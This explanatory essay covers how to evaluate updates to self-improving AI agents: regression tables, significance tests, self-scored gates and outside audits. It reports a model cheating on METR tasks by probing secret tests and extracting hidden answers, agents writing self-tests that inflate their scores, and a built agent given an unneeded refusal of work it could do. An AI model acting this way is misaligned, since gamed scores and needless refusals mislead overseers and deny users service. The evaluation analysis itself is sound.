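| | Unchanged questions answered correctly (of 80) | Changed questions given the old answer (of 20) | Changed questions given the new answer (of 20) | Score by the old key | Score by the current key |
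|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 72 | 18 | 0 | 90 | 72 |
| Agent A | 71 | 2 | 17 | 73 | 88 |
| Agent B | 55 | 18 | 1 | 73 | 56 |

Agent A learned the new policy and lost almost nothing else, while agent B ignored the policy and forgot 17 answers that were still correct. Both lose 17 points when graded with the old answer key, so they seem to have forgotten the same amount.

An evaluator can distinguish wanted from unwanted forgetting by scoring questions whose answers have changed separately from those whose answers have not, using the currently correct answer for each. The unchanged group should include questions closely related to the changed facts. For example, if the exchange period is still 30 days, a question about it tests whether the system wrongly applies the new return period to exchanges.

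The correct answer to some questions depends on a date. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that the same input can require different answers in different tasks. A customer who bought a coat before the return policy changed, for example, may still have 30 days to return it. An agent will answer this customer incorrectly if it has erased the old rule or can't tell which rule applies, so it needs to keep the old rule and know when it ended.

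Abilities can become obsolete too. A shop that no longer sells phones may accept a large drop in the score for phone repairs in return for better answers about laptops, and it can set a different limit on the drop for each column of the matrix. Before it sees the results of the update, the shop should also list the facts that have changed, and someone other than the developer should approve the list. Otherwise the developer can claim that any fall in an old score was intended.

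## Tables that show which failures an update causes

The accuracy matrix shows how far each ability has fallen, but not which wrong answers the system now gives. A confusion matrix shows this. It has one row for each true class and one column for each class the system can choose, and each cell counts the cases with that combination. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake.

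### Where the wrong answers go

Suppose the shop's agent also reads incoming messages and forwards each one to the refunds, late-parcels or warranty team. The shop tests it on 100 held-out messages of each kind, before and after an update that taught it mostly about warranty claims. Each cell gives the count before the update, then after.

| True subject | Sent to refunds | Sent to late parcels | Sent to warranty |
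|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 90 → 60 | 6 → 5 | 4 → 35 |
| Late parcel | 9 → 5 | 85 → 80 | 6 → 15 |
| Warranty claim | 32 → 2 | 28 → 3 | 40 → 95 |

The update raises overall accuracy from 71.7% to 78.3%, so an acceptance gate based on accuracy alone would let it through. But the warranty team now receives 35 refund requests and 15 messages about late parcels. The warranty label's precision, meaning the share of messages given that label that are really about warranties, falls from 80% (40 of 50) to 65.5% (95 of 145).

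After the update, the refunds team receives 67 messages, of which 60 are real refund requests, so precision has risen from 69% to 90%. Another 40 refund requests went elsewhere. Recall, the share of a class's cases that the system finds, has therefore dropped from 90% to 60% for refunds. The update looks like an improvement to the team because it never sees those 40 requests, so an evaluator needs recall as well as precision.

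Precision also depends on how common each kind of message is. If 800 of every 1,000 messages were about refunds and 100 were about each of the other subjects, 390 messages would go to the warranty team at the same error rates, and only 95 of them (24%) would be warranty claims. A test with equal numbers of each kind makes the problem look much smaller.

Image classifiers that learn classes in stages are known to mistake older classes for newer ones. In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 100 classes of object, 20 at a time. To limit forgetting, they stored some of the old images and mixed them into the later training. After the last group, the confusion matrix still showed a strong bias towards the 20 newest classes.

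They traced it to an imbalance in the training data. They could store 2,000 old images, so the network was trained on about 25 examples of each of the 80 old classes and 500 of each new one. They suspected that most of the harm was in the last layer, which turns the network's features into a score for each class. When they froze the other layers and retrained the last one on all the data, accuracy over the 100 classes improved by 20%. The network could still distinguish many of the old classes, but its last layer was biased towards the new ones. Accuracy remained below that of a network trained on everything, so the update had damaged the other layers too.

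Their repair changes only the scores of the new classes:

corrected score = α × score + β

They choose α and β using a small, balanced set of images held out from the earlier training. If the shop's model gave a message a score of 2.0 for refunds and 2.3 for warranty, an α of 0.8 and a β of 0 would reduce the warranty score to 1.84, so the message would go to the refunds team. On 1,000 classes from ImageNet, the final network beat the better of two leading rival methods by 18.5%.

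*Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey, calls this tendency task-recency bias. The bias probably also explains why two methods in Farquhar and Gal's digit test got only the newest pair right. This evidence comes from image classifiers, and an agent built on a language model may fail differently. The matrix can still help to distinguish a bias toward one category from a lost ability to recognise another. If the misfiled refund requests had been split evenly between the other two teams, the agent might no longer recognise a refund request. Since 35 of the 40 went to the warranty team, the shop should first check whether the agent has become too quick to call something a warranty claim.

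### The same cases, before and after

Like the accuracy matrix, two confusion matrices can hide regressions behind an equal number of new successes. A paired table keeps track of individual cases by setting the old version's result on each one against the new version's. Suppose the shop runs both versions on the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
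| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but the update also causes 60 regressions, which is 7.5% of the cases that the old version got right.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) define a negative flip as a problem that the old version of a model solved and the new version fails. The negative flip rate is the share of old successes lost this way. They compared older and newer releases of open-weight models that had been updated by people, not by the models themselves. In five pairs from the same model families, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, each new release failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5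 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In image classification, negative flips are most likely when an update adds new classes, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

Sheng and Lu found that regressions on multiple-choice questions were largely confined to cases about which the old version was unsure. This was less true of mathematics, and on HumanEval the old version's confidence predicted regressions little better than chance. They also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. In the best of three cases they highlight, this avoided 29.4% of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two had no clear net gain, because the old version also fails on requests that the new one would have handled.

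Some apparent regressions occur without an update, as the repeated tests of the frozen Qwen3-8B showed, and a steady total can hide them. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7, so it must have lost four correct rejections and gained three. A paired table would have shown a negative flip rate of 44% (4 of 9) without any update. On another group of 20 flawed items, the model changed its verdict on only 1.

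The frozen-version control therefore needs its own paired table, made from two runs of the old version. If 55 cases pass in the first run and fail in the second, most of the update's 60 regressions could be noise. If only 5 do, the update has probably caused real regressions.

### Could the gain be luck?

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether a paired table contains good evidence of a difference between two versions. It ignores the 860 cases on which the versions agree, because they favour neither. If the two versions were equally good overall, each of the 140 changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

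(newly right − newly wrong)² / (newly right + newly wrong) = (80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) = 400 / 140 ≈ 2.86

A value of 2.86 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09 under the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance roughly 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it. For the shop, that gives 2.58 and a p-value of 0.11.

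The same gain in accuracy can be much stronger evidence if fewer cases change. With 30 cases newly right and 10 newly wrong, accuracy still rises by 2 points, but the statistic is 400 / 40 = 10 and the p-value is about 0.002. An evaluator can't calculate the p-value from the two accuracy figures alone, so developers have a good reason to publish the paired counts.

When few cases change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In an illustration from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 cases and breaks 1. Nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. In *SEAGym*, one self-editing agent went from solving 34 of 80 old tasks to 43, with 13 newly solved and 4 newly failed. The exact p-value is 0.049, while the more conservative chi-square version gives 0.052. Because these fall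 on either side of 0.05, the result is best treated as borderline. The 80 tasks had also guided the agent's updates, so even a clear result would not be held-out evidence.

Many agents receive a graded score instead of a pass or fail. The evaluator can take the difference between the two versions' scores on each task, randomly reverse the signs of these differences thousands of times, and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses this kind of test on an agent that had edited itself. The researchers fixed five measures in advance and ran each held-out task with 48 fresh random seeds. On every measure, the edited agent did better on most tasks, so a few unusual tasks can't explain the gain.

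The evaluator also sets a limit on regressions in advance, because McNemar's test doesn't measure whether the shop's regressions are tolerable. If an update fixed 100 cases and broke 100, the statistic would be zero, even though the update would have broken 12.5% of the cases the old system got right.

### How many cases a comparison needs

A gain that misses the threshold may still be real, because the test may have been too small to detect it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the standard formula for the number of cases a paired test needs. To apply it, an evaluator scores each case +1 if it is newly right, −1 if it is newly wrong and 0 if nothing changed.

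1. The average of these scores is the gain, 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02.
2. Their variance is 0.08 + 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.1396.
3. A 5% threshold contributes 1.96 to the formula, and 80% power contributes 0.84. (Power is the chance that the test will detect a gain of this size if it exists.)
4. The number of cases is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1396 / 0.02², or about 2,700.

The shop's 1,000 cases are therefore too few to detect a 2-point gain reliably. If the shop tested each version on a different set of cases, it would need about 6,000 per version, because some of the difference in scores would come from one set being harder. Kotawala similarly found that in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, a paired test, which uses the same cases for both systems, typically needed less than half as many cases as an unpaired one.

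The calculation assumes that the true gain is 2 points. If the shop noticed the update because of its high score, part of the measured gain may be luck. With a true gain of 1 point and the same number of changed cases, the test would need about 11,000 cases. Kotawala distinguishes between planning a test around a gain chosen in advance and using the observed gain to judge whether a test was large enough. He also warns against using power calculated from the observed gain to argue that a ranking is true or false.

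Related cases provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine comparisons were too close to call with that many questions, and the number rose to six when the analysis allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject. For the same reason, the shop's 1,000 cases would be weaker evidence if many of them came from a few customers.

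### The gate's verdict against the held-out result

Even a well-measured update may have passed the gate for the wrong reason. To test the gate, an evaluator needs a table that compares the gate's decisions with held-out results. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of such a table. It measures how well language models build agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data, and builds an agent for one of seven jobs, such as checking invoices or rebooking flights. In one setting, the model also writes its own tests and keeps a new version of the agent only if the score on those tests rises. The researchers then score the agent on held-out tasks.

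They examined 24 update steps from 13 agents that Claude Opus 4.8 had built. On 10 steps, the self-score and the held-out score moved in the same direction, and on 1 they moved in opposite directions. On 6, the self-score rose but the held-out score did not change. On the remaining 7, the self-score fell or stayed the same. These counts fill in only one of the nine cells of the full table:

| Self-score | Held-out score rose | Held-out score unchanged | Held-out score fell |
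|---|---|---|---|
| Rose (the gate accepts) | a | 6 | b |
| Unchanged | ? | ? | ? |
| Fell | c | ? | d |

Cells a and d add up to 10, b and c add up to 1, and the four cells with question marks add up to 7. An accepted update that makes the agent worse is also a false accept, so the true number of false accepts is 6 or 7. If all 10 agreements were joint rises, the gate accepted 16 or 17 updates, and at least 37.5% of them were false accepts. If some of the agreements were joint falls, the share was higher. The gate could have rejected from 0 to 8 real improvements.

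Srivastava and colleagues say the self-score was right on 10 of 17 steps. This count leaves out the 7 steps on which the self-score gave no signal or gave one that the held-out result neither confirmed nor contradicted. On the task of answering questions from customer records, for example, the self-score did not change while the held-out score fell by an average of 2.2 points.

From the first version to the last, the self-score rose by an average of 16.9 points per build and the held-out score by 3.2. These figures come from different cases and scoring rules, so their ratio is not an exact measure of how much the models exaggerated their gains. But the self-score was clearly a poor guide to the size of a gain. On the invoice task, it rose by 54.9 points in a single step while the held-out score did not change.

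The 24 steps probably make the self-score look better than it is, because the researchers excluded eight builds that had top scores on their own tests from the start. Across all seven models, 86 of 132 builds (65%) reached at least 99% on their own tests, and 26 did so before any optimisation. The test sets were small, with a median of 7.5 cases, but their size doesn't fully explain the perfect scores. If the tests had been as hard as the held-out tasks, an agent that succeeded 60% of the time would have passed eight independent cases in a row less than 2% of the time, and no model reached an average of 60% on the held-out tasks in this setting. Many of the tests must have been too easy or have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

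Switching off the whole optimisation step made no detectable difference to the final agents. For Opus 4.8, the step's estimated effect was −2.7 points, with a margin of error from −15.7 to +10.4, so a sizeable benefit or harm is still possible.

An evaluator can make the same table for any gate, including the sealed audit gate from the Atari experiments, and can choose a stricter definition of failure. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a bad accept as an accepted update that gains less than the gate guaranteed. For example, an update that gains 1 point when the gate guaranteed 3 is a bad accept. If a run has no bad accepts and the mix of tasks stays the same, the run's total gain is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains.

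### Tables for open-ended work

A customer's message has one right destination, but an agent that repairs software or plans a trip can fail in countless ways. To build a table for such work, the evaluator has to sort the failures into categories. *EvoLink-Bench* suggests distinguishing between a wrong decision, a missing tool and an execution problem. Suppose the shop's agent adds a tool for looking up orders to its own harness, and the shop compares the old and new versions on the same 200 requests:

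| Old version's result | New: success | New: wrong decision | New: missing tool | New: execution problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 130 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong decision | 6 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Missing tool | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Execution problem | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Successes rise from 144 to 156, and failures from a missing tool fall from 16 to 2, so the tool seems to work. But 10 requests that the agent used to handle now end in a wrong decision. The shop should read those 10 transcripts first. For instance, the agent may be trusting the order record when the customer has given it newer information.

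Like the scoring rules, these categories should be fixed in advance, so the evaluator should write them down along with the evidence that each one requires. Srivastava and colleagues sort their builds by rules applied in a fixed order:

1. If the model never submitted an agent, the build failed. This happened in 28 of 287 builds.
2. If most of the agent's test cases failed because it crashed or broke the required format, it has an execution failure. There were 87 of these.
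3. If the agent ran but scored below a cutoff for its task, it is low-scoring, as 75 were.

Another 78 reached the cutoff. These four groups contain 268 builds, and the published table doesn't place the other 19.

Reviewers also assign each low-scoring agent a cause from a list of six, under rules meant to prevent easy guesses. To blame a failure on a requirement that the model never asked about, a reviewer must connect the omission to something the agent did wrong, and pointing out that the model asked few questions isn't enough. Reviewers may not choose the category for other design flaws just because they can't explain a failure.

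Two people should label the failures separately, without knowing which version produced which transcript. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 70 of 100 failures as wrong decisions, 20 as missing tools and 10 as execution problems, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the failures. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. With so much disagreement, a rise in wrong decisions from 28 to 33, as in the shop's table, could come from the labelling alone.

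Two raters can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they are copies of the same language model. Srivastava and colleagues combined manual reviews with labels from a language model and reported no measure of agreement, so a reader can't tell how much the categories depend on who applied them.

### When a failure has several causes

A table with one category per failure is easy to read, but many failures have more than one cause. The 28 builds that never produced an agent had 45 recorded problems between them. For low-scoring agents that showed several problems, Srivastava and colleagues chose the category with the most supporting test runs and broke ties using a fixed order of categories. A category's place in that order can therefore affect how common it appears. An evaluator can avoid this by recording every supported cause and letting the category counts add up to more than the number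 of failures.

Sometimes the test is at fault. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu (2026) used an automated procedure to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks and problems with the agent in 35 of them. Hu chose the tasks because agents kept failing them, so the audit doesn't show how common such defects are in the benchmark as a whole. But a table that allowed only one cause per failure, either "agent" or "benchmark", would misdescribe almost half of these failures.

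Even a convincing explanation may account for only some of the failures. In AppSci-Bench, GPT-5.5 built a banking agent on the assumption that the agent couldn't look up customers by email or name, although it had the tools to do so. One of its five tests rewarded the agent for asking for a customer ID instead. The optimisation step then added a refusal to the agent, and the self-score rose from 0.785 to 1.0. The agent succeeded on 5 of the 97 held-out tasks. Srivastava and colleagues found the refusal in two of the failed conversations, but they don't claim that it caused every failure or that removing it would raise the score by a particular amount.

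*EvoLink-Bench* has a similar limit, since its results can't establish which update changed an agent's performance. To find out whether the refusal caused a failure, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks several times with and without it. Even then, a task that still fails without the refusal doesn't prove that the refusal was harmless. If the agent also lacks a tool that the task requires, the evaluator will see an improvement only after repairing both faults.

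## Developers' own reports and outside evaluators

Many of the results described so far come from people who tested their own systems. How much an outside evaluator would add depends on what the developer claims, and for an ordinary benchmark score it may be very little.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, checked developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model that Epoch had also tested and compared the developer's score with its own. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

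| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. None of the eight gaps between Epoch's scores and the published ones is statistically significant. The average gap across the seven scores that developers reported themselves is 1.1 points. Six of those seven are higher than Epoch's, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

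The comparison can't rule out small exaggerations, because a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Epoch's standard errors seem to include random variation from the choice of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so a paired comparison could probably have detected smaller gaps. Still, the comparison is good evidence that leading developers did not grossly inflate these scores.

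Outsiders could check the scores because anyone with access can put the same questions to the same frozen model. Like the auditor who reran the shop's 200 search requests, they confirmed the number but did not learn whether the model had seen the questions before. Outsiders would find it much harder to repeat a measurement behind a company's claim that its AI is helping to build its own successor.

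### Evidence from inside the company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an internal measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", the AI can complete most of a task from a general request under human supervision.

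According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5. The figures come from an Anthropic index, for which the company used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records.

A modest bias in those ratings could substantially inflate the share of work led by Claude. Suppose AI led or collaborated on exactly 90% of the work, and the rater wrongly marked one in ten collaborative pieces as led by Claude. The true share led by Claude would then be about 19%, not 26%. But an error that large should also have pushed February's figure well above 1%, provided that much of the work was already collaborative and Anthropic used the same rater for both months. The reported rise is therefore more believable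 than the exact figure of 26%.

The index also measures who did the work rather than its quality, so it could rise if Anthropic gave Claude more tasks, even if the results got worse.

An outside evaluator could check Claude's ratings without running a new test of Claude, by having two people independently rate a random sample of the same records and comparing their ratings with Claude's. Anthropic appears open to something like this. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation.

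Eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had an "automated research intern", according to its own measurements. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on the help the system may receive, so an outsider would have to choose both before testing the claim.

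Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much work it gives to agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI acknowledges that its supply of computing power had grown too.

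OpenAI's data on success are more relevant. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have been the harder ones. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the rise could partly reflect better-chosen tasks. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

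OpenAI reports these limits itself and calls its measurements preliminary, which makes its account more credible. But outsiders can't examine the underlying sessions, so they can't tell how often the classifier wrongly labeled a failure as a success.

An outside evaluator can sometimes help just by reading the developer's argument closely. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a survey about use of the model, which METR thought revealed little because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

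METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but explicitly excludes the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### Three results from one test

Outside evaluators must also make choices that can change a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

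The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it hid code in an early submission to find out about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
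| As if the attempt had not happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the test to measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the model's horizon is shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure and longer if it counts as success.

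Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the job done properly, but it may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no results on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

A developer who published only one of these numbers would be truthful but would give readers a poor idea of the result. The choice of number would matter even more when comparing versions of a self-improving agent, because an update that taught the agent to cheat more would raise its score under one rule and could lower it under another.

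METR nonetheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so an independent evaluation can depend partly on the developer's evidence.

### Which harness should the evaluator use?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran all models in a deliberately simple harness to compare them on equal terms. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. ChatGPT and Codex instead keep the reasoning and summarise a conversation when it gets too long.

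When OpenAI made both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights. The games test how well a model learns from experience, so discarding its reasoning removed part of what they were meant to measure.

In September 2026 ARC Prize published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

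| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At every level of reasoning effort, switching harnesses made a larger difference than going from no reasoning effort to the maximum within either harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at $17,332 for the maximum-effort run compared with $26,098 for the other harness.

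ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result, because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison of models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a customer might get from the features that the developer built for its own model. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a gain of nearly 55 points rather than the 92 that the reports implied.

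The same issue arises if the harness changes. If the shop's agent had rewritten its own tools and prompts, an evaluator who moved its model into a standard harness would remove the improvement before measuring it. But if the shop claimed that retraining had improved the model itself, the evaluator would need to run the versions from before and after retraining in the same harness.

### Original researchers as examiners

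In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do research with no agreed answer, which time horizons and puzzle scores don't measure. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and time on graphics processors for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

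One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to. The reviewers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both scores meant rejection. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. In the second project, for example, the agent argued that no working signals existed after only a few had failed.

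The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. The reviewers also thought many of the agents' early ideas were reasonable, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones within about ten hours, after small and unconvincing experiments.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's claim to have a research intern, because OpenAI described well-defined tasks under human direction. But they show that this description leaves out important parts of a researcher's job, such as recognising when the evidence is too weak or when to start again.

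Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers assess the drafts. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it usually returned a "weak reject", which was too generous, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the harsher AI reviewer could recognise a good paper or would reject everything.

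The study's main limitations, which Kirgis and colleagues discuss, are its small size and lack of blinding. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of producing a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept. If that estimate were right for each question and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Two rejections are therefore little evidence against a 30% success rate, though they are strong evidence against a 90% rate.

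The reviewers are among the study's co-authors. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This could have lowered the scores, but it probably didn't make good papers look bad. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents' own reviewer also rejected them.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, acknowledge in their essay about it, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), that they are known for taking a side in the debate about self-improving AI. Their view, as the paper describes it, is that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent. The two want future teams to include people who disagree with them. Outside evaluators can have a stake in the result even if nobody pays them for a particular answer.

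One reader of the essay commented that the test measures the model together with its harness, and that a better harness might lead to more sensible use of time and money. Kirgis and colleagues had tested this by repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. This makes it less likely that one faulty harness caused the failures, although it was a single run on a question they had already used.

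### What an auditor of a changing system needs

In most of these cases, the evaluator tested one version of a model. To check a claim that a system has improved itself, an evaluator also needs access to earlier versions of the system.

| What the auditor needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Snapshots of the weights, memory and harness | Running the old and new versions on the same tasks in the same week |
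| A log of updates, including rejected ones | Seeing what changed, how many candidates competed and which scores decided between them |
| Records of training data and stored memories | Checking whether the test tasks, or close copies, have already reached the system |
| Control of the tasks and the scoring | Preventing the developer from choosing the cases, the harness or the rule on cheating |
| The right to publish | Reporting a disappointing result as readily as a good one |
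| The right to test again | Finding out whether an old result still holds after the system changes |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a version it describes as "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about the risks. This is far more than an ordinary customer gets, but METR's list of what it received includes no earlier snapshots or training-data records. METR says traditional pre-release testing can't show whether later models misbehave less or have only become better at avoiding detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

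With an update log, an auditor can also build on earlier evaluations instead of starting again every time. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on its earlier evaluation of GPT-5. It judged the new model a low-risk step because it saw no critical changes in the design, the training incentives or what the model could do in the world. It also estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. This approach is reasonable if the information about the update is complete. If the developer left out a change to the training rewards, the old evaluation could give false reassurance about the new model.

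The records matter because some claims cannot be checked from a model's answers alone. *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) describes a method that is supposed to let a language model learn one subject after another with almost no forgetting. The method adds components to the model and does not replay old training text or tell the model which subject it is learning. Ganguli, an independent researcher, ran the tests himself. He does not disclose in the paper how the method works, but he offers access under a confidentiality agreement.

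The headline result is a backward transfer score of −0.007 for a Llama model that learned prose, then Python code, then mathematics. Ganguli calculates this score from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so the result means that predictions for earlier subjects became about 0.7% worse. Ordinary training scored −0.374, but that model started from random weights, while the Llama model had already been through its original training. When Ganguli also started his method from random weights, it scored −0.095, which reduced its advantage from about 51 times to about 4 times. He describes only the smaller figure as a strictly matched comparison, although the ordinary model in that comparison trained on half as much text per subject.

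Some of TFGN's remaining advantage may come from learning less in the first place, as with the digit-reading network that trained for only one pass. In tests with a smaller pretrained model, ordinary training cut perplexity by 75% on the subject it learned best, while TFGN cut it by 49% on its own best subject. The subjects were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

An outsider with model snapshots from before and after each training stage could use fresh text to measure forgetting without knowing how the method works. If TFGN's snapshots did well, that result would be a valid measurement. But the outsider would need the training-data records, or a chance to run the method on data they had chosen, to confirm that training had replayed no old text, because a model trained with replay might give similar answers. Without the method, other researchers also can't test whether it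 works on other models or which of its parts produce the result.

### Secrecy, access and money

Developers have good reasons for some limits. Copies of a model's weights are valuable to thieves, and an update log could teach competitors how to build a similar system. METR itself thinks it reasonable for a developer to review a report to keep trade secrets out of it. Evaluators can address many of these concerns by working on the developer's premises. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a summary of proposed ways to track how far AI has taken over research, also suggests sharing some of the most sensitive figures only with governments or outside auditors.

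Evaluators also need to keep their test tasks secret. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, they usually have to send it the tasks, which could then end up in later training. An evaluator can ask the developer for a written promise to delete the requests, and can keep some tasks for later snapshots of the model. Publishing old tasks once they are retired would still let other people judge whether they were fair.

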